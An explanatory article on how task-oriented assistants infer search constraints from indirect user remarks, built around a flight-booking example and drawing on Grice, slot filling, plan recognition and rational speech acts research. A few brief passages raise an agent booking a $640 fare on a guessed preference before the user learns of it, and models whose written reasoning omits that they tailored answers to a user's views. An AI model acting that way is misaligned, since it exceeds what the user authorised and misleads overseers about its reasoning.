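# Conversational implicature in task-oriented assistants: inferring search constraints from indirect remarks

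## What an indirect remark conveys

Conversational implicature is what a speaker conveys beyond the literal words. The hearer works it out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. The idea comes from the philosophy of language. It is useful to anyone who builds a task-oriented assistant, a program that helps a user finish a specific job such as booking a flight, because users often say things that do not sound like instructions.

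Take a user who asks an assistant for a flight from Chicago to Lisbon and adds, "I hate layovers." Three flights are on sale (the flights and the fares are both inventions):

- N: nonstop, $640
- S: one stop of 90 minutes, $430
- L: one stop of 9 hours, $310

Her second sentence is an indirect remark, which is something a user says during a task that isn't worded as a request but may bear on the task. Taken literally, it reports a feeling and mentions neither Lisbon nor the search. Still, a human travel agent who heard it and then offered L without comment would seem not to have been listening.

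### From the words to the wish

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how a hearer infers what an indirect remark conveys. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observes that talk is usually a joint effort with some shared purpose. Under his cooperative principle, speakers should therefore contribute what that purpose requires at each point in the exchange. Four groups of maxims make the principle more specific. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, though Grice was less sure about the "no more" part. Under Quality, they should say only what they believe and have evidence for. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant", and Manner covers clarity, brevity and order. Grice hoped to show that following the maxims is reasonable as well as customary, and he found the same expectations outside talk. For example, someone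 mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

In Grice's best-known example, a driver has run out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but his remark would be irrelevant if he thought it was closed. So the driver infers that the passer-by thinks the garage is open, or at least may be, and has petrol to sell.

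Grice gave a general pattern for this kind of reasoning, and the Lisbon booking fits it:

1. The user has said that she hates layovers.
2. Nothing suggests that she has stopped cooperating. She has just asked for a flight and is waiting for an answer.
3. As a bare report of her feelings, the remark contributes nothing to finding a flight, and so would break the maxim of Relation.
4. It does contribute if she thinks that her dislike should count in the choice.
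5. She can expect the assistant to see this, since anyone who deals in flights knows that some have layovers and some do not, and she has done nothing to block the thought.
6. So she has probably conveyed that she wants layovers avoided.

A person draws the conclusion without noticing the steps that lead to it. Grice allowed for that, but he counted the inference as a conversational implicature only if an argument that spells out those steps could support it.

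The conclusion at step 6 is not an entailment. A sentence entails whatever must be true if the sentence is true. For example, "I flew nonstop to Lisbon" entails that the speaker made no stop on the way. But "I hate layovers" can be true of someone who will take L to save money. The boundary between entailment and implicature has some odd cases, though none affects the booking. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, a speaker answers "Is Tom 65 or blind?" with "Tom is 65", and so implies something that the answer also entails.

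The conclusion also depends on the context. If she had said "I hate layovers" over dinner after a holiday, she would have conveyed nothing about a search. Grice called implicatures of this kind particularized and distinguished them from generalized ones, which a form of words normally carries across contexts. For example, "Some of these flights have wifi" usually conveys that some do not. A developer could, in principle, store that inference alongside the word "some", but a list of phrases would not work for "I hate layovers", because what it conveys depends on what the speaker was trying to do.

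Even generalized implicatures depend on the speaker's goals. *A computational account of comparative implicatures for a spoken dialogue agent* (Benotti and Traum, 2009) gives the example of a hungry person who asks whether anyone ate the brownies and is told that Fred ate some of them. She infers that some are left. If she had just found out that the brownies contain strychnine, she would infer from the same answer that Fred needs a doctor, and how many remain would hardly matter.

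An implicature is not part of what the words mean, so it is cancellable: the speaker can withdraw it without contradiction. She can do this explicitly, as in "I hate layovers, but a short one is fine", which withdraws any suggestion that only N will do, or "I hate layovers, but just get me the cheapest", which withdraws nearly everything. Context can also cancel an implicature. If she has already told the assistant that her employer pays for the lowest fare and nothing else, the remark is only a grumble about L, which she is about to book anyway. (Grice's own statement of the test covers generalized implicatures, but later writers apply it to particularized ones too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, applies it to a woman who turns down a party by saying "I have to work" and could have added that she might get away early.) So an assistant that acts on the implicature is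 acting on something the user can take back in her next sentence without having lied or changed her mind.

### Four readings

"She wants layovers avoided" is still vague. At least four more definite readings are compatible with it.

| What the user may have meant | What becomes of the flights |
|---|---|
| Nonstop only | N stays; S and L go |
| Nonstop if the price is reasonable | N, if $640 seems reasonable to her; otherwise the others are back in play |
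| No long layover | N and S stay; L goes |
| A complaint that asks for nothing | All three stay, in the order they had before |

Grice allowed for the last reading, though it looks like a breach of Relation. He thought the common aim of an over-the-fence chat may be no more than taking an interest in each other's passing concerns, and a grumble is relevant enough to that. People seldom talk to chatbots purely for company, at least in conversations they share publicly. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, classified 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025, and found that 2.3% of the 2023 prompts and 1.6% of the 2025 prompts were purely sociable. They classified whole prompts, though, so those figures would not count a grumble attached to a request for a flight.

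The maxim of Quantity might seem to narrow the possible readings of "I hate layovers". If the user wanted only nonstop flights, she could have said "Nonstop only", which is shorter, so her remark would convey that she does not insist on them. Hearers use the same well-established reasoning to get from "some" to "not all".

The problem with this derivation is that similar reasoning can support a different conclusion. In another of Grice's examples, two people are planning a trip through France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." That answer is also less informative than it should be, but here Grice concludes that the speaker does not *know* which town. Applied to the booking, this reasoning suggests that the user has not said "nonstop only" because she doesn't yet know whether she would insist on it, perhaps because she has not seen the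 fares. Critics such as the philosopher Wayne Davis, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out at length, make this point. They argue that similar premises yield a denial in one case and ignorance in another, that the maxims don't determine which conclusion to draw, and that the derivation looks compelling mainly because the reader already knows the answer. Exaggeration makes the inference even less reliable, since people say they hate many things that they put up with every week.

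Grice conceded part of this. Where several explanations would each make sense of the remark, and the list of them is open, he held that the speaker has implied a disjunction of them. His critics reply that he has then given up the claim that the maxims require any one implicature. That may be a serious loss for philosophy, but the concession is arguably the most useful part of the theory for an assistant, because it shows where derivation from the maxims stops. An assistant can infer from the maxims that the remark probably bears on the search, and in which direction. To choose among the four readings, it needs evidence about this user and these flights, and has to estimate how probable each reading is.

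### Indirect requests, and why people hint

"Is there anything nonstop?" is also indirect, but in a different way. It is literally a yes-or-no question, but "Yes" would be a true and useless answer. Philosophers call this an indirect speech act, in which the speaker performs one act, here a request, by performing another. In an essay that also appears in his *Expression and Meaning* (1979), John Searle gives the example "I want you to do it", which is a statement about the speaker but chiefly a request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry gives another example, "Could you close the door?", to which people respond by closing the door.

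In all these cases the hearer can tell that there is a request and roughly what would satisfy it. A user who says "Is there anything nonstop?" is asking the assistant to show nonstop flights, though she may still buy S once she has seen them. A user who says "I hate layovers" states only what she dislikes, and leaves the hearer to infer what she would accept instead and whether she wants the assistant to do anything at all.

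Much of the research on indirectness in assistants concerns requests. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, lists ten ways to ask for information indirectly, including stating a wish, giving the reason for needing it, and admitting to being slightly unsure about it. Each of the ten stands in for a definite question. *Making Task-Oriented Dialogue Datasets More Natural by Synthetically Generating Indirect User Requests* (Mannekote, Nam and colleagues, 2024) uses examples like "It's cold in here" for "turn up the heating", and requires each one to point to a single available value. "A luxurious seat" fails this test because it could mean more than one class of cabin. The rule is sensible for a test set, since somebody has to mark the answers, but it excludes open-ended remarks like "I hate layovers".

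People usually speak indirectly to each other out of politeness, as when "I have to work" serves as a gentler refusal than "no". Šekrst and Karlić doubt that this explains indirect prompts to chatbots, which have no feelings to spare in the relevant sense, and their data support this doubt. Indirect forms rose from 34.3% of directive prompts in 2023 to 41.7% in 2025, while the share with markers such as "please" fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. Among the indirect forms, polite questions such as "Can you translate this song?" fell by half, and sentence fragments and pasted text without any instruction took their place. The share of task prompts that did not name the desired action also rose, from 37.1% to 52.0%. Follow-ups such as "Continue" account for part of this, but the share among opening prompts alone still rose from 32.4% to 44.6%. Šekrst and Karlić think users are saving effort by leaving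 the interpretation to a system that they now trust to do it. They acknowledge that the change may also reflect who was using ChatGPT by 2025. The data also include only conversations that people chose to publish.

Economy explains a fragment like "to English" well, but it explains "I hate layovers" less well, because "nonstop" would have been shorter. More likely, the user has not decided what she wants. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) heard this repeatedly when they interviewed eight travellers and nine professional travel agents for *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*. "Sometimes I don't know what I am trying to ask," one traveller told them. Another knew what sort of hotel she liked but could not turn it into keywords or filters. A mother looking for child-friendly restaurants discovered part of what she meant when she read a review calling one of them the noisiest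 the reviewer had ever been in. The agents expect clients to be unsure. When a client says he likes hiking, one agent asks whether he means paved paths or dirt trails through the mountains.

Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common this pattern is, but it closely fits the booking. Before she sees a fare, the user may have no view on whether avoiding 90 minutes in an airport is worth another $210. If so, none of the four readings is correct yet, and better inference would not help, because she has no preference to infer until she sees the options.

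### Slots, filters and ranking penalties

The assistant has to turn the remark into something a flight search can use. For a long time that meant filling slots, which are fields that each take a value, such as origin, date or number of stops. Mannekote and colleagues explain that a designer lists the things a user might want to do and the slots each requires. Buying cinema tickets, for instance, may need a film, a date and a number of people. The program collects the values and submits them much as a web form would. In such a system, "I hate layovers" can either set the number of stops to zero or leave the slot empty.

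Setting the number of stops to zero creates a filter, or hard constraint, which removes every option that fails it, leaving only N. The alternative is a ranking penalty, or soft constraint, which lowers options with a disliked feature in the list without removing them. With a penalty on stops, S and L score worse than they would on fare alone, but the user can still pick either.

The first of the four readings requires a filter on stops, and the second requires a penalty for them. The third, "no long layover", also requires a filter, but on the length of the stop. A system whose only relevant slot is the number of stops cannot represent this constraint. The fourth, a complaint, requires no change to the search.

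Researchers pointed out the limits of slot-filling well before the current assistants arrived. *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research* (2018), a position paper, objects that slot-filling treats the user as someone who supplies the values the system has asked for, when real users answer questions with questions and make indirect requests. It favours treating conversation as planning, so that the system works out what the user is trying to achieve. *A Few-Shot Semantic Parser for Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues with the Precise ThingTalk Representation* (2020) gives an example in which the same words can imply different constraints, so a record of what the user mentioned is not enough. A user looking for a cheap restaurant asks, "Do you have anything with Indian food?" She probably wants cheap Indian food if the system has just reported plenty of cheap places, but has probably given up on cheap if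 it has just reported that there are none.

Some assistants built on language models still use slots. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a model that turns each message into a few short commands, including one that sets a slot, so a request to send John money starts a transfer and enters John as the recipient. Newer agents have more freedom. The travel agents in *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a test environment with simulated users, can query search tools, talk to the user, or submit a choice, in any order. Those in *AcCoRD* (2026) search for and book two to four items per trip, from flights to restaurants, for simulated users who leave hard and soft preferences out of their opening request. An agent like this can treat a dislike of layovers as a matter of degree when it reranks flights, which a number-of-stops slot alone does not allow. It can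 also complete the purchase, so it could act on a guess about what "I hate layovers" means and charge the user $640 before the user learns that it inferred a constraint.

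## Recognising that a remark bears on the search

Before an assistant can work out how much the user hates layovers, it must decide whether her remark concerns the search at all and, if so, which attribute it concerns. An attribute is anything about a flight that the search can filter or rank by, such as the fare, the airline, or the number and length of stops. The assistant can err by missing a relevant remark and ranking L first because L is cheapest, or by taking idle talk for an instruction and rearranging the results for no reason.

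"I hate layovers" is among the easiest remarks to recognise as relevant to a flight search, because it names the attribute. A program could detect it with a list of words for stops.

Suppose the user says "I have a bad knee" instead. A flight search has no field for this, so the assistant needs to know that hours of sitting can make a bad knee worse, that an aisle seat leaves room to stretch a leg, and that changing planes usually means a walk. The remark bears on several attributes, and it gives reasons both for and against a stop. N would keep her in her seat for the whole crossing. S would let her stretch, but she would have 90 minutes to reach another gate. L involves the same walk without the hurry, but she would then spend most of nine hours sitting in the airport. Her knee almost certainly matters to the booking, most obviously to the choice of seat, but an assistant that concluded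 "nonstop" would be guessing.

"My last trip was a nightmare" is harder still, because it may have no bearing on the search. She may have missed a connection, or the hotel may have had bedbugs. If she says it just after seeing L, a reasonable guess is that she objects to the nine-hour stop. If she opens the conversation with it, she may only be making small talk. Grice's derivation doesn't show whether the remark bears on the search, since a complaint can be relevant to the conversation without being relevant to the search. Sometimes the correct result of this first step is "no attribute" or "can't tell yet". Most of the research gives little guidance on when this is the case, because the test sets contain very few remarks of this kind.

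### What earlier systems caught and missed

In 2001, members of the public telephoned experimental travel-booking systems in the Communicator project, which the US military research agency DARPA ran with several universities and companies. *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (Wallis, 2023; first appeared in 2008) examines two of the calls line by line. In one, a man wanted to fly from Atlanta to London on an early evening in September. The system could find only a United flight and asked if that would be OK. He answered that he preferred British Airways. The system searched for British Airways flights, reported that there were none, and offered the United flight again.

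So the system did recognise the attribute but, in Wallis's reading, missed why the caller had mentioned it. He had answered a yes-or-no question with neither yes nor no, because he was keeping the United flight in reserve while he found out about British Airways. He asked about the airline twice more, apparently because he didn't believe that it had no flights to London. (Wallis presumes that the database listed only American airlines.) When he gave up and asked for "the original", the system moved on to an Air Canada flight connecting in Toronto. Soon afterwards he told it to go back, and it offered him the same flight again. He then had to ask twice to start over.

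Wallis relies on his own sense of what the caller meant, as is usual in conversation analysis, and another reader could dispute parts of the account. But "the original" is hard to explain unless the caller still had the United flight in mind. The system had to match "British Airways" to the airline field, which was the easy part, and also recognise that the preference bore on a decision the caller had not yet made.

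Taskmaster-2, a later collection from the slot-filling period, shows what developers trained their systems to detect. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Taskmaster-2*, it contains 17,289 spoken dialogues in seven domains, including flights. According to TensorFlow's catalogue entry, crowd workers played the users and trained call-centre operators played the assistant. Annotators then marked the words that gave a value and labelled them with a slot name.

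In the flight dialogues hosted on Hugging Face, "nonstop", "direct flight" and "no layovers" all carry the label for stops, but so does "layover" in "Can I have a layover, then?", where the user wants a stop. Another label covers only the word "Wi-Fi" in a request for a flight *without* wifi. These labels identify the attribute, but a reader needs the rest of the sentence to tell whether the user wants it.

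Reasons and circumstances have no label. One user told the operator, "I need to visit a friend", which probably had no bearing on the search beyond the destination. Another asked for a nonstop flight to Seattle and added, "So, I can study enough." This user also wanted no wifi, perhaps for the same reason. The remark about studying could have helped, because there were no nonstop flights and the user's reason for wanting one was the best clue to an acceptable alternative. The user accepted a 12-hour layover in Chicago, but the operator never asked whether it would suit studying.

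A program that learned only from these labels would pick out "nonstop" and ignore the remark about studying. Current assistants can use the whole conversation, so the Communicator call and the Taskmaster-2 labels are not evidence of how they behave. But users still mention things that databases don't store.

### Facts about the customer

Fukunaga, Nishikawa and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Implicit Conditions in Database Search Dialogues*, measured that gap for people looking for a home. They used 986 Japanese chats in which one crowd worker played an estate agent and another played a customer. Each customer was given one of ten profiles. In one, the customer is leaving a studio flat to live with her boyfriend and wants a kitchen that will help her become a better cook. The agent could not see the profile and had no real database to search. The agent ended the chat once they had enough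 information for a search.

The researchers took 38 search fields from a Japanese property website and added a tag for "Other". Two annotators then tagged every utterance in 50 of the chats, including the agents' questions, with the fields it concerned. Removing greetings, closings and similar utterances left 1,194. "Other" was the most common tag, at 12.0% of one annotator's tags and 10.4% of the other's. About 94% of the "Other" tags marked something that would help narrow the search, which the researchers call an implicit condition.

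Most of the implicit conditions were facts about the customer, such as how many people would live in the home, where they worked and how they commuted. The rest were vague requests, such as asking for a safe neighbourhood, which bears on both the area and what is nearby. "I have a bad knee" states a fact about the customer.

Fukunaga and colleagues give two reasons why adding more fields would not work. A property database describes properties, and it would be impractical to add everything about a family that might affect its choice of home. People also differ in what they count as good, so the same circumstance can call for different values. Both reasons apply to flights. An airline's database has no field for a passenger's bad knee, and two passengers with equally bad knees may disagree about whether a stop makes the trip easier or harder. The people playing agents asked about the customer's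 life instead, probably because one answer could determine the values of several fields.

Utterances with no relation to the database were very rare. One annotator found seven and the other found three. These counts don't show that an assistant can safely treat everything it hears as relevant, because the crowd workers were playing customers. They had a profile to get across, little reason to say anything else, and no real previous trip to complain about.

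The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect). But in a third of the cases where they differed, one had chosen a field and the other had chosen "Other". For example, when a customer who came home late wanted somewhere "populous and bright even at night", one annotator filed this under surrounding facilities and the other decided that no field covered it. So it can be unclear even whether a remark names an attribute or only hints at one.

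Later that year, Fukunaga, Nishikawa and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of Implicit Conditions in Database Search Dialogues*, trained programs to connect such remarks to fields. Their better program made a separate yes-or-no decision for each field, based on which words appeared in the customer's remark and the agent's preceding question, regardless of order. The researchers tested it on the three most common fields using the F-measure, which is high only when a program finds most of the true cases with few false alarms. The program scored 0.79 for surrounding facilities, 0.89 for floor plan and 0.88 for floor area.

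These scores are good for such a simple method, but the test was easy. Human annotators had already picked out the remarks that fitted no field, so the program never had to find them among ordinary ones. The same ten customer profiles appeared in both the training and the test data. The program also identified only the field, so it could learn that "I will live alone" concerns the floor plan, but not that one bedroom is enough.

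The researchers also wanted the program to identify the words that justified its choice, so that a system could use them in a question to the customer, such as "As you live alone, one bedroom place is large enough, isn't it?" It was much worse at this than at choosing the field, with an F-measure of about 0.5 on individual words, so a program can evidently pick the right field without being able to identify the words that justify it.

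### Indirect wording and natural wording

Mannekote and colleagues tested how much harder a request becomes when the user gives only a reason for it. Their IndirectRequests dataset contains 453 requests, which the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote under instructions to imply a value without mentioning it. In one, the user likes sharing a ride to reduce their carbon footprint, which implies a shared taxi. Crowd workers then ticked every value that each request could imply. They also estimated how likely an average six-year-old would be to make the connection. (The researchers had first asked for a rating of "complexity", but found that people understood the word too differently.)

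Mannekote and colleagues tested the requests on a slot-tracking program built on T5, a small language model by today's standards. It filled the slot correctly 51.2% of the time on ordinary requests and 13.3% of the time on indirect ones. They do not claim that large models have the same trouble, and one of their results suggests otherwise. When they asked GPT-4 which value a request implied, or whether the request was ambiguous, its answers matched those of the crowd workers 84% of the time. That figure may overstate GPT-4's ability, since it had helped to write the requests. Still, by 2024 the difficulty seems to have been mostly with small models.

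This is encouraging for remarks like the one about the bad knee, but it doesn't help with remarks like the one about the nightmare trip. The researchers required every request to suit its setting, so nobody asks for a sandwich while buying a bus ticket. An assistant that assumed every remark implied some search value would therefore do well on this test but read too much into what real users say.

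A machine-written hint may also differ from what people say when nobody has given them a value to hint at. In *Coached Conversational Preference Elicitation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2019) collected more natural descriptions by having people talk about films. In each conversation, one person played a digital assistant, typing lines that a synthetic voice read aloud, and a crowd worker answered through a microphone. The person playing the assistant asked which films the worker had liked and disliked and why, and tried not to suggest categories. The collection has 502 conversations and 11,972 utterances.

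Genres came up in 95% of the conversations, but a person's name came up in only 33%, even though film databases hold good records of actors and directors. When people gave their reasons, they tended to talk about the story, the characters, or how violent a film was. One person liked *Arrival* partly because it had no unnecessary action scenes, a quality that few film databases record.

The researchers who designed the labels also applied them to the conversations. When two of them labelled a sample independently, they agreed on 75% of the labels, counting partial matches. In a further 6% of cases, they marked the same words but gave them different labels, usually because one saw a preference where the other saw a neutral description. A flight assistant will face the same problem with remarks like "My last trip had two layovers", which might be a complaint or just a statement of fact, and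 often there will be no single right interpretation.

### What kind of reply a remark calls for

Some remarks call for sympathy, whether or not they also call for a search. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, sort indirect prompts into three classes according to what a helpful reply should do first:

- **Information-seeking** prompts call for an explanation.
- **Direction-seeking** prompts call for advice or action. "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" is one, since the speaker presumably wants it fixed.
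- **Expressive** prompts convey a feeling or a judgement and call for acknowledgement. "Why does this always happen to me?" is usually one.

"My last trip was a nightmare" is expressive under these rules. "I hate layovers" is ambiguous. On its own it is a judgement without a request, but during a booking the most helpful first move is probably to do something about the flights. The classes also don't cover attributes, so an assistant that classifies a remark as expressive still has to check whether it bears on the search.

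Hota and Jokinen ran three experiments with 30 prompts, which they wrote to fit the classes. In the first, 51 participants read short definitions of the classes and sorted the prompts. They agreed only moderately, with 72% choosing the most popular class on a typical prompt and 43% on the most disputed one. The researchers then compared five language models with the most popular human choice. GPT-4o matched it on 26 prompts, GPT-4 on 22, Mistral 7B on 16 and Llama 2 on 15. GPT-3.5 matched it on 10, the number expected from random guessing among three classes. All of these models are now well out of date.

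The second experiment tested whether stating a prompt's implied intent to the model improves the answer. Models answered each prompt with and without a short description of the prompt's class, and 84 participants rated a selection of the answers on five-point scales, without seeing the two versions side by side. Answers generated with the description scored higher for both relevance and quality, but the gains were modest. Scores rose by about a third of a point on each scale for expressive prompts, and by a quarter of a point for relevance and 0.4 for quality for direction-seeking prompts. For information-seeking prompts, neither gain was statistically significant.

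In the third experiment, 29 new participants saw pairs of answers side by side and chose the one from the better-informed model 67.6% of the time. This is weak evidence about preferences for answers in general, because the researchers chose the ten pairs from cases where the earlier ratings differed by more than two points.

Stating the intent helped, at least with these older models, but the researchers supplied that intent. A working assistant would have to infer it and would sometimes get it wrong. Offering nonstop flights to someone who only wanted sympathy might well be worse than replying with no guidance at all, and none of the three experiments tested this.

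### Reading a cue and acting on it

An assistant can understand a remark and still not use it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, which mainly studies whether a model's written reasoning mentions that it is tailoring an answer to the user. In one preliminary check, 11 models saw text about a person and definitions of two opposing sides, and had to name the side that the text pointed to. Every model was right more than 80% of the time. In a second check, 15 models answered a question with the same kind of text in view, and their answers followed the person's preference in 43% to 58% of cases. The rate was lowest when the model had to infer the preference from raw material returned by a tool, and highest when the user's message contained a plain summary.

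The difference between the two figures should not be read as a rate of failure to act, because a model may be right not to act on some of the cues. The cues concerned whether the user was liberal or conservative, utilitarian or rule-bound in ethics, egalitarian or elitist, sceptical or deferential, expert or novice. They appeared in profiles, emails, Slack messages, personal notes and browsing histories. In one scenario, about a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees, a model that doesn't adjust its answer to the user's politics may be doing the right thing. The same reasoning does not justify ignoring a remark such as "I hate layovers".

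The figures also come from separate tasks and partly different models. With only two sides to choose from, some answers will match the user's side by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but probably did not remove it, by counting only cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without the cue.

The study does illustrate that the two abilities need separate tests. The reading task gives the model both the question and the possible answers. In the Lisbon booking, nobody asks the assistant what the user thinks of layovers, so it has to think of the question itself while dealing with dates and fares, and then apply the answer to the search. It might answer correctly if asked and still list L first. It might also recognise what the remark implies and rightly leave the list alone, because the user's employer pays only for the lowest fare. A developer who finds L at the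 top should therefore ask the model directly what the remark implied, and then check the search it ran.

End-to-end tests suggest that agents often fail to meet unstated requirements. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models in 205 simulated scenarios. Each scenario combined a simple-looking request with an unstated requirement that the agent could discover by exploring. Some requirements concerned accessibility, as a bad knee would, and others privacy or the risk of a catastrophic mistake. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios. Labs have released stronger models since that test in February 2026, so the figure is probably too low for the best current ones. The overall pass rate also doesn't distinguish agents that never noticed a requirement from agents that noticed it and went ahead anyway.

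## Working out what the speaker probably meant

After the assistant recognises that "I hate layovers" bears on the search, it still has several readings to choose from, and Grice's maxims don't rank them. Researchers have tried two ways of ranking them. The older method looks for a goal that the speaker could sensibly be pursuing by making the remark. The newer one estimates how likely a person with each possible preference would be to say those words.

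### Finding the plan behind a remark

People usually speak to get something done, so a hearer can treat an utterance as a step in a plan and infer the speaker's goal from it. *Interpreting and Generating Indirect Answers* (Green and Carberry, 1999) describes a program that does this for indirect answers to yes-no questions. Green and Carberry cite an earlier study of 25 English conversations, in which 13% of responses to ordinary yes-no questions were indirect. Some of their own examples come from telephone calls between travel agents and clients.

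In their account, someone who answers such a question plans a full answer, which consists of a direct answer and perhaps some supporting information. An indirect answer is the supporting information alone, from a speaker who expects the hearer to fill in the rest. Suppose a woman asks a friend whether he is going to campus tonight, and he replies, "My car's not running." The program interprets the reply as follows:

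1. It knows that an answer is due, so it sets up a candidate plan for each answer that it can recognise: yes, no, partly, probably and probably not.
2. It discards any candidate that conflicts with what the woman already believes about her friend's beliefs and goals.
3. For each remaining candidate, it looks for a link between the reply and the missing direct answer. Here it finds an obstacle, because both people know that he would normally drive to campus and that driving requires a working car. That supports "no".
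4. If it finds no link, it tries adding an unstated step. "My car has a broken timing belt" has no direct connection with going to campus, but a broken timing belt stops a car from running.
5. It ranks the candidates that survive. It prefers those that need fewer unstated steps and account for more of what the speaker said.

Because the candidates are ranked, later words can change the interpretation. If the friend mentions the broken timing belt and then says he will take the bus, "yes" becomes the best candidate.

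The same procedure would work if the assistant had offered S and the user had answered, "I hate layovers." Disliking layovers is an obvious obstacle to accepting one, so she probably means "no". But in the Lisbon booking she volunteers the remark, and Green and Carberry's program depends heavily on the expectation that an answer is due. Without that expectation, they point out, it would be hard to explain why "My car's not running" means that the speaker is staying at home, when it could equally mean that he will rent a car. To interpret an unprompted remark, an assistant needs a much longer list of possible customer goals.

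A program can also treat seemingly wasted effort as a clue, and researchers had implemented this idea by 1998. The program finds a plan that connects the remark to one likely goal, then checks whether an easier plan would reach the same goal. If so, a rational speaker must have had a reason for choosing the harder one. She may have had a second goal or wanted to avoid a side effect of the easier plan. If the user's only goal were to see nonstop flights, she could say "Nonstop only," which requires no inference. So she may also want the assistant to take her feelings into account when it compares the fares, or she may be avoiding a commitment that would remove S before she has seen it.

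Both explanations are plausible, but the method doesn't show which is more plausible. Green and Carberry's ranking has a similar problem, since "nonstop only" and "nonstop if the price is reasonable" would each explain the remark with one unstated step. Plan-based programs can produce good explanations, and a developer can inspect the reasoning behind each one. But an assistant that might spend $640 of someone's money also needs to estimate how probable each explanation is.

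### Comparing what she said with what she could have said

The main probabilistic method is the rational speech acts (RSA) framework, which the cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. It models a listener who reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a simpler listener.

In the formulas below, *u* is an utterance and *m* is a meaning the speaker may have in mind. P(*m*) is the prior, the probability of that meaning before she spoke. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the program scales the results to add up to 1.

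The simpler listener is the literal listener, who rules out only the meanings that would make the words false:

L₀(*m* | *u*) ∝ ⟦*u*⟧(*m*) × P(*m*)

Here ⟦*u*⟧(*m*) is 1 if the utterance is true under that meaning and 0 if it is false. The speaker then prefers words that would lead the literal listener to her meaning, though she also prefers to save effort:

S₁(*u* | *m*) ∝ exp(α × log L₀(*m* | *u*) − C(*u*))

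C(*u*) is the cost of the utterance, such as its length, and α controls how strongly she favours the clearest wording. This form of the equation appears in *PleaSQLarify* (2026), which applies RSA to database searches in everyday language. Finally, the pragmatic listener hears the words and uses Bayes' rule to work back to the meaning:

L₁(*m* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *m*) × P(*m*)

The result is the posterior, the probability of each meaning now that she has spoken.

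Three meanings are enough for the booking example. The user may accept only a nonstop flight. She may strongly dislike layovers but accept one on the right terms, which covers both "nonstop if the price is reasonable" and "no long layover". Or she may just be complaining. Suppose the priors for these meanings are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively. Both the priors and the fares are invented.

The user who needs a nonstop flight could say "Nonstop only" or "I hate layovers". "Nonstop only" is true under just one of the three meanings, so a literal listener would be certain of her meaning. "I hate layovers" could be true under all three, so that listener would still give her meaning a probability of 0.2. With α at 1 and equal utterance costs, she is therefore five times as likely to say "Nonstop only". If those were her only two options, she would say "I hate layovers" one time in six. A less careful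 speaker, with α at 0.5, would say it about three times in ten.

The table uses 0.3 for her. The other two likelihoods are guesses. Someone with a strong but flexible dislike has no equally short way to say so, and someone with nothing to ask for usually won't mention layovers while booking.

| What she may mean | Prior | Chance of saying "I hate layovers" | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
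| Nonstop only | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Strong dislike | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Mere complaint | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.29, and dividing each by 0.29 gives the posteriors.

Her remark, "I hate layovers", mostly shifts probability from "mere complaint" to "strong dislike" and barely changes the probability of "nonstop only". Evidence that she minds layovers should raise the latter, but someone who needed a nonstop flight would often have said "nonstop only", which lowers it again. If people who need a nonstop flight were as likely to say "I hate layovers" as people with a strong dislike, the posterior for "nonstop only" would be 0.26 instead of 0.21.

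The listener's prior can matter more than the speaker's words. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), a study of alerts in a time-critical task, notes that a listener with a strong prior for one interpretation can resolve a message that would leave another listener uncertain. Suppose the user has already said that her employer pays only for the lowest fare. The priors might then be 0.02 for "nonstop only", 0.08 for "strong dislike" and 0.9 for "mere complaint". With the same likelihoods, the posterior for "mere complaint" would be 0.70.

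### The FlightPref experiment

Most early work on the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) framework concerned single exchanges, such as working out which object a speaker is referring to. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) used it to infer lasting preferences and tested it on flight booking. They observed that the way a person asks for something gives information beyond the request itself. A user who wants a particular flight can ask for "the one with the short stop" or "the $430 one". Both identify the same flight, but the first suggests that she cares about the length of the stop and the second that she cares about the fare.

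To study this, researchers designed a game called FlightPref and recruited pairs of online workers to play it, one as the customer and one as the assistant. Only the customer could see a set of preferences, which gave a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to each of eight flight features, such as the airline, the price and the number of stops. The value of a flight was the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The researchers drew the weights at random, so some customers had to play someone who liked long stopovers.

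In the first round, both players saw three flights, and the customer described the best one in their own words. In each of the five later rounds, they saw three new flights, and the assistant could either guess the customer's favourite or ask for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong guess lost 100, and asking lost 20. The customer therefore had an incentive both to identify the right flight and to teach the assistant their general tastes.

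The players produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. Some utterances identified a flight by its price and revealed little else, while others listed most of the customer's likes and dislikes. Many, such as "one stop that is short", did a bit of both. The researchers kept the 91 highest-scoring games for testing.

Their model is a pragmatic listener that infers the weights. It assumes that customers choose their words for two reasons:

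S(*u* | *θ*, flights) = *w* × P_action(*u* | *θ*, flights) + (1 − *w*) × P_reward(*u* | *θ*)

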